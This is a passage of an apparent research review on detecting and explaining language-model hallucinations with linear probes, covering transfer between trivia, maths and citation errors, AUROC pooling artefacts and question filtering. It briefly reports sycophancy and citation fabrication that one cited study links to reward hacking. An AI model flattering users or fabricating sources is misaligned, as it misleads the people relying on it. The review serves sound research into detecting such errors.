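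They checked 58 sources, 34 from their collection of 312 papers and reports and 24 from further searches, and none met the test. They stress that this leaves the question open and does not show that reasoning training is harmless. They also cite evidence that letting the same model think for longer can improve its recall. Solutions containing a wrong fact do end in a wrong answer more often than other solutions, but they may just come from harder questions, so this doesn't show that longer thinking is harmful.

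### What recall experiments could have predicted

It could have been predicted from recall experiments that models sometimes misstate facts they know. The extraction errors that Yu, Cao and colleagues described are similar. It was also predictable that models would accept false premises, since Gao and colleagues had already produced this behavior with short questions.

Missing knowledge accounted for only about 11% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's wrong maths answers, which would have been harder to predict. By comparison, failed enrichment accounted for 22% to 67% of the recall errors that Yu, Cao and colleagues classified. The two studies define knowledge differently. Maths problems also rarely depend on obscure facts, so trivia errors are a poor guide to how often missing knowledge causes errors in maths.

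It is still unclear whether the recall account can explain a mistake such as 17 × 24 = 398. Hu, Hu and colleagues show that a model can often get the fact right when asked separately, but none of these studies checked whether a signal like the one for known names appears before the mistake. Researchers could also use activation patching to copy the internal state from the separate, correct calculation into the solution at the point where the model writes 398. If the model then wrote 408, that would suggest that it can use the right product in this context but had failed to produce it.

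Goel and colleagues could separate detecting an error from predicting a wrong final answer only because their problems had several steps. After making an error in a written solution, the model may repair it, carry it forward or reach the right answer anyway. A good result on trivia with one-word answers would not show which of the two a probe can do, because the wrong word is itself the wrong answer.

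## Do detectors trained on one kind work on another?

A wrong birthday, a false reference and a wrong answer to a multiplication problem might all produce the same pattern in a model's internal state. If they do, a linear probe trained to detect one of them should also detect the others. In published tests, some probes perform almost as well on new material, while others do no better than guessing.

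### How to read a transfer table

To test transfer from trivia to maths, researchers train a probe on right and wrong trivia answers and score it on maths answers. They also train a probe on maths and score it on the same maths answers, to see how well a probe can do there. Here are some made-up AUROCs:

| | Tested on trivia | Tested on maths |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on trivia | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Trained on maths | 0.70 | 0.80 |

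The useful comparison is down a column. On maths, the trivia probe reaches 0.62 and the maths probe 0.80. Comparing 0.62 with the trivia probe's own 0.90 would exaggerate the loss, because maths errors are harder to detect even with a probe trained on them. Since guessing gives 0.5, a rough measure of transfer is:

share of the signal kept = (AUROC of the transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of the task's own probe − 0.5)

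Here the trivia probe keeps 0.12 / 0.30, or 40%. An AUROC well below 0.5 means a probe ranks the answers backwards. Such a probe has still picked up something related to errors in both tasks, but the relation has opposite signs in the two tasks.

### From false names to wrong maths answers

The best evidence that different errors share a signal comes from Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They asked models for long, detailed answers about general topics, famous people and court cases, and included prompts that encourage citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date or reference and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted items with either of the last two labels as hallucinations.

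The training data for the two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, consisted of about 22,000 long answers from five models and 3,000 answers to trivia questions. The probe scores every token, and a name or date gets the highest score of any token in it. Maths solutions have no such entities, so the researchers used the highest token score in the whole solution. The table shows the probe's AUROC next to that of the best of three uncertainty measures.

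| Test | 8B, linear probe | 8B, best uncertainty measure | 70B, linear probe | 70B, best uncertainty measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.854 | 0.760 | 0.867 | 0.714 |
| Long medical answers | 0.856 | 0.665 | 0.873 | 0.647 |
| Trivia | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.842 |
| Maths (the MATH dataset) | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.793 |

The maths scores are evidence of transfer, and they are high for a probe trained on names, dates and references. A stronger detector, which also makes small changes to the model, reached 0.885 and 0.875 on maths. The trivia scores aren't evidence of transfer, because the training data included trivia.

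It is less clear what the probe detects in the maths solutions. In the 8B model, it did no better than semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times, so the probe may be detecting general uncertainty. There is also no comparison with a probe trained on maths, so we can't tell what share of the signal carried over. Taking the highest token score in each solution also tends to give longer solutions higher scores, because they have more tokens. This probably explains little of the probe's performance, since length alone barely predicted errors in the maths solutions that Sun and colleagues studied, though they used other models.

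The labels are another source of doubt. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 examples. When the researchers planted 904 errors in text based on Wikipedia, the labelling procedure caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Because "insufficient information" counts as a hallucination, some true but obscure names are probably mislabelled. This could train the probe to detect obscurity, though the maths result suggests that it detects more than that.

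Obeso and colleagues did not design the method for reasoning errors, and they write that the extent of the generalisation needs further study. They also point out that many false claims connect real things in the wrong way, so there is no false entity to detect. The headline figures combine all kinds of entity, so they don't show how well the probe does on citations alone.

### Why long answers make better training data

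In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the same researchers trained some linear probes only on long answers and others only on trivia. On trivia, the probes trained on long answers scored within 0.05 of those trained on trivia. On long answers, the trivia probes scored about 0.10 below those trained on long answers, no matter how many trivia examples the researchers added.

Most interpretability work on hallucination uses trivia questions, the kind of data that transferred worse. One possible reason for the worse transfer is that each trivia question has a single answer, so a probe can do well by recognising which questions are hard or which names are obscure. A long biography contains both true and false details about the same person, so knowing that the person is obscure doesn't help a probe tell which details are false. Another possible reason is that long answers contain a wider range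 of details. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and both kinds of data are mostly about named entities and dates.

The detectors also worked on text written by other models, with scores usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. This is useful in practice, but it weakens the evidence that they detect the mechanism behind fabrication. When Llama reads a false date that Mistral wrote, no failure of recall has occurred in Llama. A detector that works almost as well on such text probably responds to something a model can detect while reading, such as an implausible detail, and may not help explain why the model that wrote the text made the mistake.

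### One boundary or several

Earlier researchers hoped that one probe might work everywhere. A linear probe divides a model's possible internal states with a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, with mostly correct answers on one side and mostly wrong ones on the other. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a single boundary on more than 40 datasets and tested it on familiar and new tasks. Training on more varied datasets improved the results considerably, while adding more examples mattered less. The researchers took this as evidence that a universal boundary may exist.

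In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion. They trained probes on seven datasets, mainly in Qwen 2.5 7B, and tested each probe on all seven. The probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA), but transferred poorly to and from biology questions and two sets of maths problems. Orgad and colleagues had already reported similar failures across a wide range of question sets.

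To explain the failures, Azizian and colleagues compared the directions of the probes' weights using cosine similarity. This is the same calculation as Dassen and colleagues' alignment score, so unrelated directions score near 0. The TriviaQA and NQ probes had a similarity above 0.7, while most pairs were below 0.5. The researchers call these lower-scoring pairs nearly orthogonal, which is too strong. Two random directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional internal state have an average similarity of only about 0.013, ignoring the sign, so a pair at 0.3 would still have a good deal in common. Similarity also accounted for only about a third of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.35).

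They also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the dimensions. The probes for TriviaQA and NQ shared more than 30% of their chosen dimensions, and most other pairs shared less than 15%. But choosing dimensions this way may be as unstable here as it was for H-neurons, so a small overlap is weak evidence that the probes use different information.

The failure on biology is also puzzling, because biology questions with short answers still test factual recall, and Cavus and colleagues found that neuron classifiers trained on trivia worked well on a set from the same biomedical source. Azizian and colleagues read the state at the end of the answer, whereas the neuron classifiers of Gao and colleagues use the answer's own tokens. The failure may therefore depend partly on the model and the method.

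### Training on several tasks at once

Training on more tasks may not be enough to make a probe work on a new one. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of their datasets and tested them on the seventh, where they did much worse than probes trained on that dataset. A more flexible classifier with 16 sub-networks didn't help. But Liu and colleagues used 40 datasets, so both results can be right.

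A single probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well on each task as a probe trained only for that task. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four, but probes trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, did not. Training on all of these together gave high scores on each, which the paper presents as evidence of directions that represent truth in general.

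A joint probe can succeed without any shared signal, though. Suppose that w₁ detects trivia errors, w₂ detects maths errors, and the two are unrelated. The sum of the two probes gives each answer the score:

(w₁ + w₂) · h = w₁ · h + w₂ · h

The w₂ term adds little more than noise on trivia answers, so w₁ determines the ranking there, while w₂ determines it on maths answers. One set of weights then contains two separate detectors. Azizian and colleagues found that adding the weights of their separate probes worked about as well as joint training, which fits this account. Success on a task left out of training is therefore much better evidence of a shared signal than success on the tasks used in training.

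The failures can also have more than one explanation. For each dataset, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) computes a direction from the difference between the model's average internal states for hallucinated and correct answers. Directions from different datasets had similarities of at most 0.154, while directions from within one dataset were about seven times as similar. The paper considers whether the datasets contain different types of hallucination or differ in prompt format and labelling, and it favours the first explanation because of the sevenfold gap. But answers within a dataset also share their format and labelling, so either explanation would produce the gap.

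The same study found that 500 examples from a new dataset were enough to bring the average AUROC above 0.70, so practical detectors may need fairly little new data to overcome poor transfer.

### Further from recall

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) tests probes on tasks that move gradually away from simple recall. Probes trained on simple facts worked well on other questions that required retrieving facts, but much less well on most tasks that required counting them. A probe trained on an easier counting task had an AUROC of only 0.57 on a harder one, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the harder task, so it kept about 22% of the above-chance signal. The material stays factual across these tasks while the work the model has to do changes, so the results suggest that a probe trained on recall can fail as soon as the answer needs another operation.

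Reasoning tasks share more of a signal with each other. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that distinguish written reasoning that recovers the right answer from reasoning that doesn't. Across 25 tasks, a probe trained on one task did better than chance on another in 587 of 600 pairings, in both LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. But in LLaMA the scores were modest, averaging 0.71 for two tasks of the same type and 0.65 for tasks of different types. Transfer between arithmetic and the other types was weaker still, at 0.55 to 0.63.

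Arithmetic therefore seems to be an exception even among reasoning tasks, which makes the high MATH scores of Obeso and colleagues more surprising. The two studies used different signals. Obeso and colleagues took the highest score in a finished solution, which may contain clear signs of a problem that are absent from most of its individual steps.

### Errors against a supplied text

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports the worst transfer. It studies answers that contradict or go beyond a text in the prompt, so the model did not have to recall the facts from training. It uses RAGTruth, a dataset with three tasks: answering questions from a passage, describing a business from structured data, and summarising news. The table shows the AUROC of simple linear classifiers in LLaMA-2 7B.

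| | Tested on questions | Tested on descriptions | Tested on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on questions | 0.572 | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Trained on descriptions | 0.560 | 0.556 | 0.446 |
| Trained on summaries | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.601 |

Every transferred score is close to chance, but the classifiers also did badly on their own tasks. On questions, the classifier trained on descriptions scored within about 0.01 of the one trained on questions. The table therefore shows weak detection at least as much as failed transfer. Elsewhere, the paper reports scores of 0.64 to 0.69 for the same type of classifier on these tasks, and the drop from transfer is larger when measured against those scores.

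Dubanowska and colleagues also trained detectors on all of RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, another set of questions about supplied passages. Five methods scored between 0.48 and 0.55. One likely reason for the low scores is that the share of hallucinated answers differs greatly between the RAGTruth tasks, so a detector can do well there by recognising the task, which doesn't help on SQuAD. The labelling also differed, with human annotators marking the RAGTruth answers and a larger Llama model marking the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers.

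Training on RAGTruth doesn't always lead to failure on other benchmarks. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval. The probes read the internal states of an "observer" model, which may not be the model that wrote the answer. On question answering, the AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943, and probes on three of the four observer models scored higher than they had on RAGTruth itself, which suggests that false answers in HaluEval are easier to detect. The AUROC was 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. RAGTruth also contains summaries, so two datasets for the same task can evidently differ enough to make a detector unreliable.

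The information given to the detector matters too. *TriLens* (2026) applies the logit lens at each layer and measures the entropy of the resulting word probabilities:

entropy at layer j = −Σ pⱼ(word) · log pⱼ(word)

Entropy is low when one word has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread across many words. Across four benchmarks, including TriviaQA and HaluEval, a detector built on these values averaged 0.907 on the benchmark it was trained on and 0.848 on the others, so it kept about 86% of the signal by the measure above. SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's method, uses the internal states directly. It averaged 0.778 and 0.678, so it kept about 64%. A value for uncertainty means roughly the same thing in every task, while a raw internal state also contains the topic and the format. But a detector of uncertainty will tend to miss the model's confident errors.

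### Errors on known facts under different prompts

Transfer is easiest when only the prompt changes. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts and asked them again with different instructions. The new prompts included instructions to be accurate, imitations of a hesitant user, requests for help that resembled ordinary ones, and a story with spelling mistakes about a student named Bob who only needs to pass a test. The three models then got about 4% to 14% of these questions wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful.

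Different prompts caused errors on partly different questions. For any two prompt types, only 29% to 47% of the questions that failed under either one failed under both. Even so, probes trained on one prompt type performed within 5% of probes trained on the type being tested. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the underlying mechanism stays the same across prompts.

This is good evidence of consistency within one kind of error. The questions came from the same trivia sets, the answers were at most five tokens long, and the probes always read the final answer token at the same layer. All of these conditions change when a researcher moves from trivia to a reference list or a page of maths. The result shows that a probe can still work when the wording changes, but it gives no reason to expect transfer across kinds of error.

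### Why the results differ

The range of training data is probably the most important difference. Obeso and colleagues trained on many topics and two answer lengths, while most of the failures involve a probe trained on a single dataset. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in detectors that are small language models and read only finished text. They scored the detectors with F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the wrong tokens and raises few false alarms. A detector trained on maths scored 64.6% on maths but 49.4% and 41.3% on two sets of programming problems. Adding programming examples to the training raised the programming scores to 73.6% and 70.2% and left the maths score at 64.6%. This shows only that one detector can learn both tasks, since programming was no longer new to it.

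Researchers also read the internal state at different tokens. In a false phrase such as "born in 2002", the only wrong part may be the last two digits, so a probe that reads another token can miss the error. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes to allow for this. The choice of tokens made a large difference in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026), which predicted whether a reasoning model's final response would be harmful, not whether it would be false. Reading only the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.720, while combining the strongest signals from all the tokens gave 0.925. The probe's output also changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. A detector could therefore fail on another kind of fabrication because it reads the wrong token, even if the two kinds share a signal.

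This is unlikely to explain all the failures. Azizian and colleagues tried two token positions and two depths in three models and saw similar patterns each time. But both positions were at the very end of the answer, far from the mistake if the answer is a worked maths problem.

Longer answers make this problem worse and change what the label means. On trivia, "wrong" usually describes the few words the probe reads, while in a maths solution it describes the final result, and most of the steps may be correct. Labels for long factual answers depend on what a web search can confirm. In the work on supplied texts, an answer can be true and still count as a hallucination. A probe may therefore transfer poorly just because "wrong" means something else in the new dataset.

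### What transfer can show about mechanism

When a probe transfers between two tasks, the tasks share something that a linear classifier can detect. It could be a common cause, such as answering without the necessary knowledge, or a common symptom. Uncertainty is the obvious candidate for a symptom, because a model can be uncertain about a birthday after failing to recall it and about the product of two numbers after losing track of the calculation. A high transfer score doesn't show whether the tasks share a cause or only a symptom.

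Failed transfer is just as hard to interpret. As with the citation fields, a probe may miss a shared signal because it relies on clues specific to its own task, and the same could be true of Vaddi and Vaddi's neuron classifiers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes transferred better between factual truth and sycophancy in base models than in the chat models made from them. Transfer may therefore also fail in a chat model because later training separated signals that were closer together in the base model.

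An intervention would give stronger evidence than a transfer score. Simhi and colleagues changed internal states during trivia questions by adding a multiple of the difference between the average state for correct answers and the average for errors:

new state = old state + α × (average for correct answers − average for errors)

This corrected about 13% to 21% of errors where the model knew the answer, but only 5% to 7% where it did not, even though both groups look the same from outside, as short wrong answers to trivia questions. The researchers calculated a separate direction for each group. A natural next step would be to calculate a direction from trivia errors and apply it while the model solves maths problems or writes references. If it reduced errors there without simply making the model decline more often, that would be good evidence of a shared mechanism.

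Researchers could also make the tasks more alike before testing transfer. They could ask a model for Stevie Wonder's mother, the mother of the singer of "Superstition", and the product of 17 and 24, each with a short answer and no written reasoning. The probe would then read the same part of each answer, and "wrong" would mean the same thing every time. The "Superstition" question would also test transfer to composition failures, if researchers first checked that the model knew both who sang the song and who his mother was. None of the transfer studies above includes that check.

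## How the choice of task can distort the result

A study can measure everything correctly and still give a misleading picture of hallucination, because its tasks limit which errors it can find. The four choices that matter most are which kinds of error to test, whether to pool them into one score, which questions to drop beforehand, and whether to grade whole answers or parts of answers.

### The mix of errors in the test

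Suppose a detector catches 80% of recall errors, 20% of composition failures and 10% of false citations. These numbers are invented for illustration. The share of all errors it catches is then an average, weighted by how common each kind is in the test:

share caught = 0.8 × share of recall errors + 0.2 × share of composition failures + 0.1 × share of false citations

| Errors in the test (invented) | Share caught |
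|---|---|
| Recall errors only | 80% |
| 40% recall, 30% composition, 30% citations | 32 + 6 + 3 = 41% |
| One third of each | 37% |
| 10% recall, 10% composition, 80% citations | 8 + 2 + 8 = 18% |

The detector is the same in every row. Explanations have the same problem, because one that accounts for most recall errors may account for few of the errors in a different mix.

The H-neuron study is vulnerable to this distortion. All four of its question sets consist of short questions, so the test is close to the first row of the table, although Gao and colleagues write that the sets provide "comprehensive coverage". Researchers can avoid this by publishing a separate score for each kind of error. Readers can then apply their own weights, which is useful because nobody knows how often each kind occurs in real use.

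The wording of the request also affects how many errors a test contains. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, 12 versions of open models, some of them base models and others with later training, answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. Adding a request for citations increased fabrication in the models with later training, and the change was 47.8 percentage points larger than in the base models. Asking for citations also had a bigger effect than asking for an answer of similar length, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in the one planned in advance. The absolute rates are less reliable, because the language model that checked the citations sometimes failed to find real works and counted them as fabricated. But the comparison suggests that one line of the prompt can greatly change how many fabrications the same questions produce.

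### Pooling tasks with different error rates

A detector can also look good without detecting any errors. Here is another made-up example:

| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 recall answers | 20 | 80 |
| 100 citations | 90 | 10 |

Suppose a "detector" recognises only the task and gives every citation a score of 1 and every recall answer a score of 0. AUROC compares each of the 110 wrong items with each of the 90 right ones, which makes 9,900 pairs:

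- A wrong citation against a right recall answer: 90 × 80 = 7,200 pairs, all ranked correctly.
- Two items from the same task: 90 × 10 + 20 × 80 = 2,500 pairs, all tied, so each counts as half.
- A wrong recall answer against a right citation: 20 × 10 = 200 pairs, all ranked the wrong way round.

AUROC = (7,200 + 0.5 × 2,500) / 9,900 ≈ 0.85

Within each task, the detector gives every item the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 and it can't tell a false reference from a real one. Pooling the two tasks gives an AUROC of 0.85, which would look like a good result in a paper. If both tasks had the same error rate, the pooled AUROC would also be 0.5.

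Dubanowska and colleagues found a published case. ReDeEP is a detector that estimates how much a model relies on a supplied text and how much on its stored knowledge. Its developers reported only a pooled score on RAGTruth, so Dubanowska and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each task:

| Model | Business descriptions | Questions | Summaries | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
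| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

In all three models, the pooled score is higher than the score on any single task. For LLaMA-2 7B, human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the business descriptions, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. A rule that flags every description and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.71, almost as high as ReDeEP's 0.73. This doesn't prove that ReDeEP recognises the task, but the lower scores on single tasks make other explanations unlikely. A linear probe could also identify the description task perfectly from the model's internal state, so any detector trained on such states could use the same shortcut.

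Pooling examples from different benchmarks can also mislead researchers about what a probe has found. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation). The probes were 100% accurate, but the examples of each type came from a different benchmark. When the researchers removed everything in the internal states that a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance for three types.

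The paper's title claims more than this result supports. Each benchmark supplied only one type of reasoning, so removing all linear traces of the benchmark also removes any linear trace of the reasoning type, even if the model does represent it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed a real signal. Steering the model from one type of reasoning to another worked no better than steering in random directions, but they used at most 15 questions. The study does show that when a type of reasoning and a benchmark always go together, a perfect score doesn't reveal which of the two a probe detects. A probe trained on trivia from one dataset and false references from another would have the same problem.

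Researchers can avoid this distortion by comparing right and wrong answers only within the same task and by reporting the score of a rule that predicts from the task alone. The second check would have helped with the medical neuron classifiers of Vankadaru and colleagues, where recognising the question set could account for much of one model's score.

### Questions removed before the study starts

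Researchers often drop unclear cases to make a comparison cleaner. This is reasonable, but the remaining questions may favour one explanation of hallucination over another.

| What the researchers keep | What they lose | Explanation this favours |
|---|---|---|
| Only one-token answers | Fields that don't fit together, and early mistakes that later text repeats | A single failed lookup |
| Only facts the model knows | Missing knowledge | Poor selection, failed composition or a misleading prompt |
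| Only questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong | Recall that works some of the time | A sharp line between knowing and not knowing |
| Only odd-looking invented names | Plausible names that the model mistakes for real ones | A general tendency to comply |

Like Gao and colleagues, Cavus and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question and discarded every question with one to nine correct answers. If a model has a probability p of getting a question right, the chance that the question survives is:

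chance of keeping the question = p¹⁰ + (1 − p)¹⁰

Some datasets keep a question only if the model's ten sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. If the samples are independent, a question that the model gets right half the time has about a 0.2% chance of being kept, and one that it gets right 90% of the time has a 35% chance. The remaining questions are therefore mostly those the model either knows well or can't answer, and a detector trained on them may do worse on the cases in between.

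This filter also means that the right and wrong answers always come from different questions, so a classifier can do well just by recognising hard questions. Using the discarded questions could fix this. If a model answers the same question correctly six times and incorrectly four times, a classifier can't use the question's difficulty to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

The filter can also remove every error. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the researchers used only sums that the models got right to train probes and find the neurons involved. Such data can show how a correct calculation works, but not what goes wrong in a failed one. The researchers later copied the activity of shared neurons from successful calculations into failed ones in another format, such as words instead of symbols, and accuracy in Llama-3-8B improved substantially. That is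 a good way to check whether a finding from filtered data also applies to the errors.

Some filters follow from the definition of the error. A study of composition failures, for example, has to exclude questions where the model lacks one of the facts. It can still report how many questions it excluded, as Liu, Liu and colleagues did for GPT-J and Llama 3. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether composition failures are most of a model's errors or a small part of them.

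Invented names are harder to choose well because the name can affect which kind of error the model makes. "Volor pri octacap" looks like filler text, so a model that names a manufacturer for it has probably not confused it with a real medicine. Such fabrications fit the over-compliance account of Gao and colleagues better than one based on false recognition. A name like Michael Batkin could lead to either kind of error.

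A better control is to check that an invented item doesn't exist instead of making it look strange. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* uses equal numbers of questions about well-known works, obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and works that don't exist. For the last group, the researcher compared each proposed title with four catalogues and rejected close matches in wording, then rejected titles too close in meaning to real ones. The invented titles could therefore look ordinary. The model probably can't recall the obscure works any better than the invented ones, but questions about the obscure works have correct answers. A difference in fabrication between these two groups would suggest that missing knowledge is not the whole cause.

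Even this check removes some plausible cases. In a trial, the test of meaning rejected all 30 pairs of near-duplicates, as intended, but also three of six pairs of papers that were only related. The invented works that remain may therefore be less like real papers than the ones models make up on their own.

### One label per answer, field or step

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step of a ten-step solution, that the steps are independent, and that it never corrects itself. These are again invented numbers. The share of solutions with at least one mistake is:

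1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Two researchers could report error rates of 2% and 18% for the same solutions if one counted individual parts and the other counted whole solutions. The rate for references also depends on the unit counted. When Chen and colleagues asked for five references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B got about 60% of individual fields and 89.5% of whole references wrong.

Scoring titles instead of whole references can change which model looks better. On the same lists of five, the base version of Qwen3-30B got more titles right than Qwen2.5-32B (57.1% against 45.8%), but it produced fewer than half as many fully correct references (5.0% against 10.5%).

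The choice of task also affects where in the model researchers will look for the cause. The probe for errors in years worked best at layer 2 of Qwen2.5-32B, but the probe for titles worked best at layer 64, the last one. Researchers who studied only years would therefore look near the start of the model, while those who studied only titles would look near the end. A single label for the whole reference would hide these differences. But the best layer for a probe is only weak evidence of where an error begins. The score for years, for instance, changed by just 0.04 between layer 2 and layer 62.

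Labels for reasoning raise a similar problem. The two probes of Subhnil and colleagues that ranked failures in opposite orders had learned from different labels. One learned from whether the final answer was right, and the other from the share of continuations from each point that reached the right answer. In 76% of pairs from the 8-billion-parameter model, the first probe scored a solution with a failing step above a solution that another attempt could have fixed. The second probe did so in 40% of pairs.

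The labels may not be the only reason for the reversal, because the two probes also differed in their training schedule, how much weight each step received, and which steps they could read. To measure the effect of the labels, researchers would have to train otherwise identical probes on whole-answer labels and on step labels. The effect of labelling is also uncertain in the study by Cavus and colleagues, who labelled whole responses instead of tokens. They suggest this as one reason why their interventions had smaller effects than the original ones, but they did not test it.

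It also helps to check whether a detector can find the false part of an answer. A detector that gives a false answer a high score but highlights the wrong words may be responding to something other than the error. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend this check for RAGTruth, where annotators marked the exact words that were false. Obeso and colleagues' token-level probes already do something similar for names, dates and references.

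### Do findings about circuits carry over?

A circuit is a group of components that work together on a task. If models used the same circuits for many tasks, studying only a narrow set of tasks would be less of a problem. Research on circuits offers some evidence that they do, but it comes from tasks other than hallucination.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert are at school and that Robert gives someone a ring, and it has to name Matthew as the recipient. In the other, the model reads about three coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. Both tasks require the model to notice a repeated word and use it to choose from a list. Of the 32 most important attention heads, 25 (78%) were the same in both tasks.

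The comparison also helped to explain errors. The model got only 49.6% of the colours right, and its wrong answers were always other colours from the list. Heads that suppressed the wrong name in the first task gave no useful signal in the second. When the researchers made four middle-layer heads behave as they did in the first task, accuracy on the colours rose to 93.7%. So a mechanism found in one task can explain most of the errors in another. But in GPT-2 Small, the circuit for the names had essentially no overlap with one that other researchers found for judging which number is greater.

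After reviewing this and later work, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes that researchers should not assume that a model does or does not reuse the same components in a new setting. In its experiments, some of the same heads affected answers about evidence in both symbols and ordinary language. But both tasks ended in a yes or no, so the overlap may come from how the model answers rather than how it weighs the evidence. Similarly, trivia and two-step questions could share components simply because the answers to both are names.

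It is also unclear what would count as the same mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

- They do the same job.
- They are in similar positions.
- They appear at a similar point in training.
- They interact with other components in similar ways.
- They have a similar geometry in the model's weights or internal states.

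Components of a language model can do the same job in different places. Trott looked at attention heads that focus on the previous token, in four sizes of a small model, each trained from nine random starting points. The heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their layers varied. Trott's theory is about comparing models, and Trott mentions prompts only as a possible extension, but the distinction between a component's job and its location is also useful for comparing tasks. Trivia and citations might use different neurons to do the same job, such as recognising a familiar name. If so, finding no shared neurons would be poor evidence that the mechanisms differ.

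A narrow task isn't necessarily a flaw in a study. Trott accepts that researchers who only want to describe one model don't need to worry about generalisation, though most interpretability research aims for something broader. Likewise, researchers who only want to explain one task don't need their findings to apply to others. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend narrower targets, such as checking whether a model knows a given entity, because attempts to detect hallucination in general have performed so badly. But Merullo and colleagues point out that if every task had its own circuit, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

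Gao and colleagues use the name "hallucination-associated neurons", which is broader than their tests on short factual questions can support. Their filter also removed questions that a model only sometimes gets right, so researchers would need a separate test of how well these neurons predict errors on such questions.

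## Arguments about which kinds to study first

Researchers who want to explain hallucination could start with recall because it looks simplest, look for a tendency that all kinds of error share, study each kind separately, or choose the errors that are most common and do the most harm. Much of the disagreement is about how far a finding on one kind applies to the others, which an experiment could test.

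### Starting with recall

A model that combines two facts usually has to retrieve them first, so researchers may need to explain recall before they can explain harder tasks. Wang, Chen and colleagues found some evidence for this in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*. The models they tested sometimes failed to retrieve the facts needed for a reasoning question and took a shortcut to the answer instead. When the researchers strengthened the recall of those facts, reasoning improved. This shows that some reasoning depends on recall, but not that failed recall causes most reasoning errors.

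In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain one simple case of recall completely, but only partly succeeded. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Using 1,500 athletes, they found that early attention layers combine the parts of a name at its last token. Five feed-forward layers then look up the athlete, after which a linear probe can read the sport from the internal state.

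The team could not work out how the neurons in those five layers do the lookup. One idea was that the first few layers give each name an arbitrary code, and the later layers match that code to a sport. If so, a probe for the sport in those first layers should do no better than guessing. But the probe's accuracy rose steadily through them, which rules out the simplest version of the idea. The team largely gave up after six or seven person-months of work.

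One argument against starting with recall is that a model has to memorise each fact separately, so there may be no simpler pattern to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help it work out that George Brett plays baseball. A calculation such as 17 × 24 follows a rule and may have intermediate results that researchers can look for inside the model. Recall questions are easy to ask and mark, but how the model retrieves the answer may be harder to explain fully than some kinds of reasoning.

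Recall may also involve more than one process. For prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", *Summing Up the Facts* describes several independent mechanisms that each add to the score of the right answer. A researcher who finds one of them could easily mistake it for the whole explanation.

Nanda and colleagues think researchers can do without the missing detail. They recommend treating the lookup as a closed box that turns a name into a set of attributes, and studying how later layers use those attributes. That would be enough for many questions about hallucination, such as why a model picks the wrong attribute. But they speculate that multi-step recall may work differently, so their account gives little reason to expect the same findings for composition failures.

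### One tendency behind many errors

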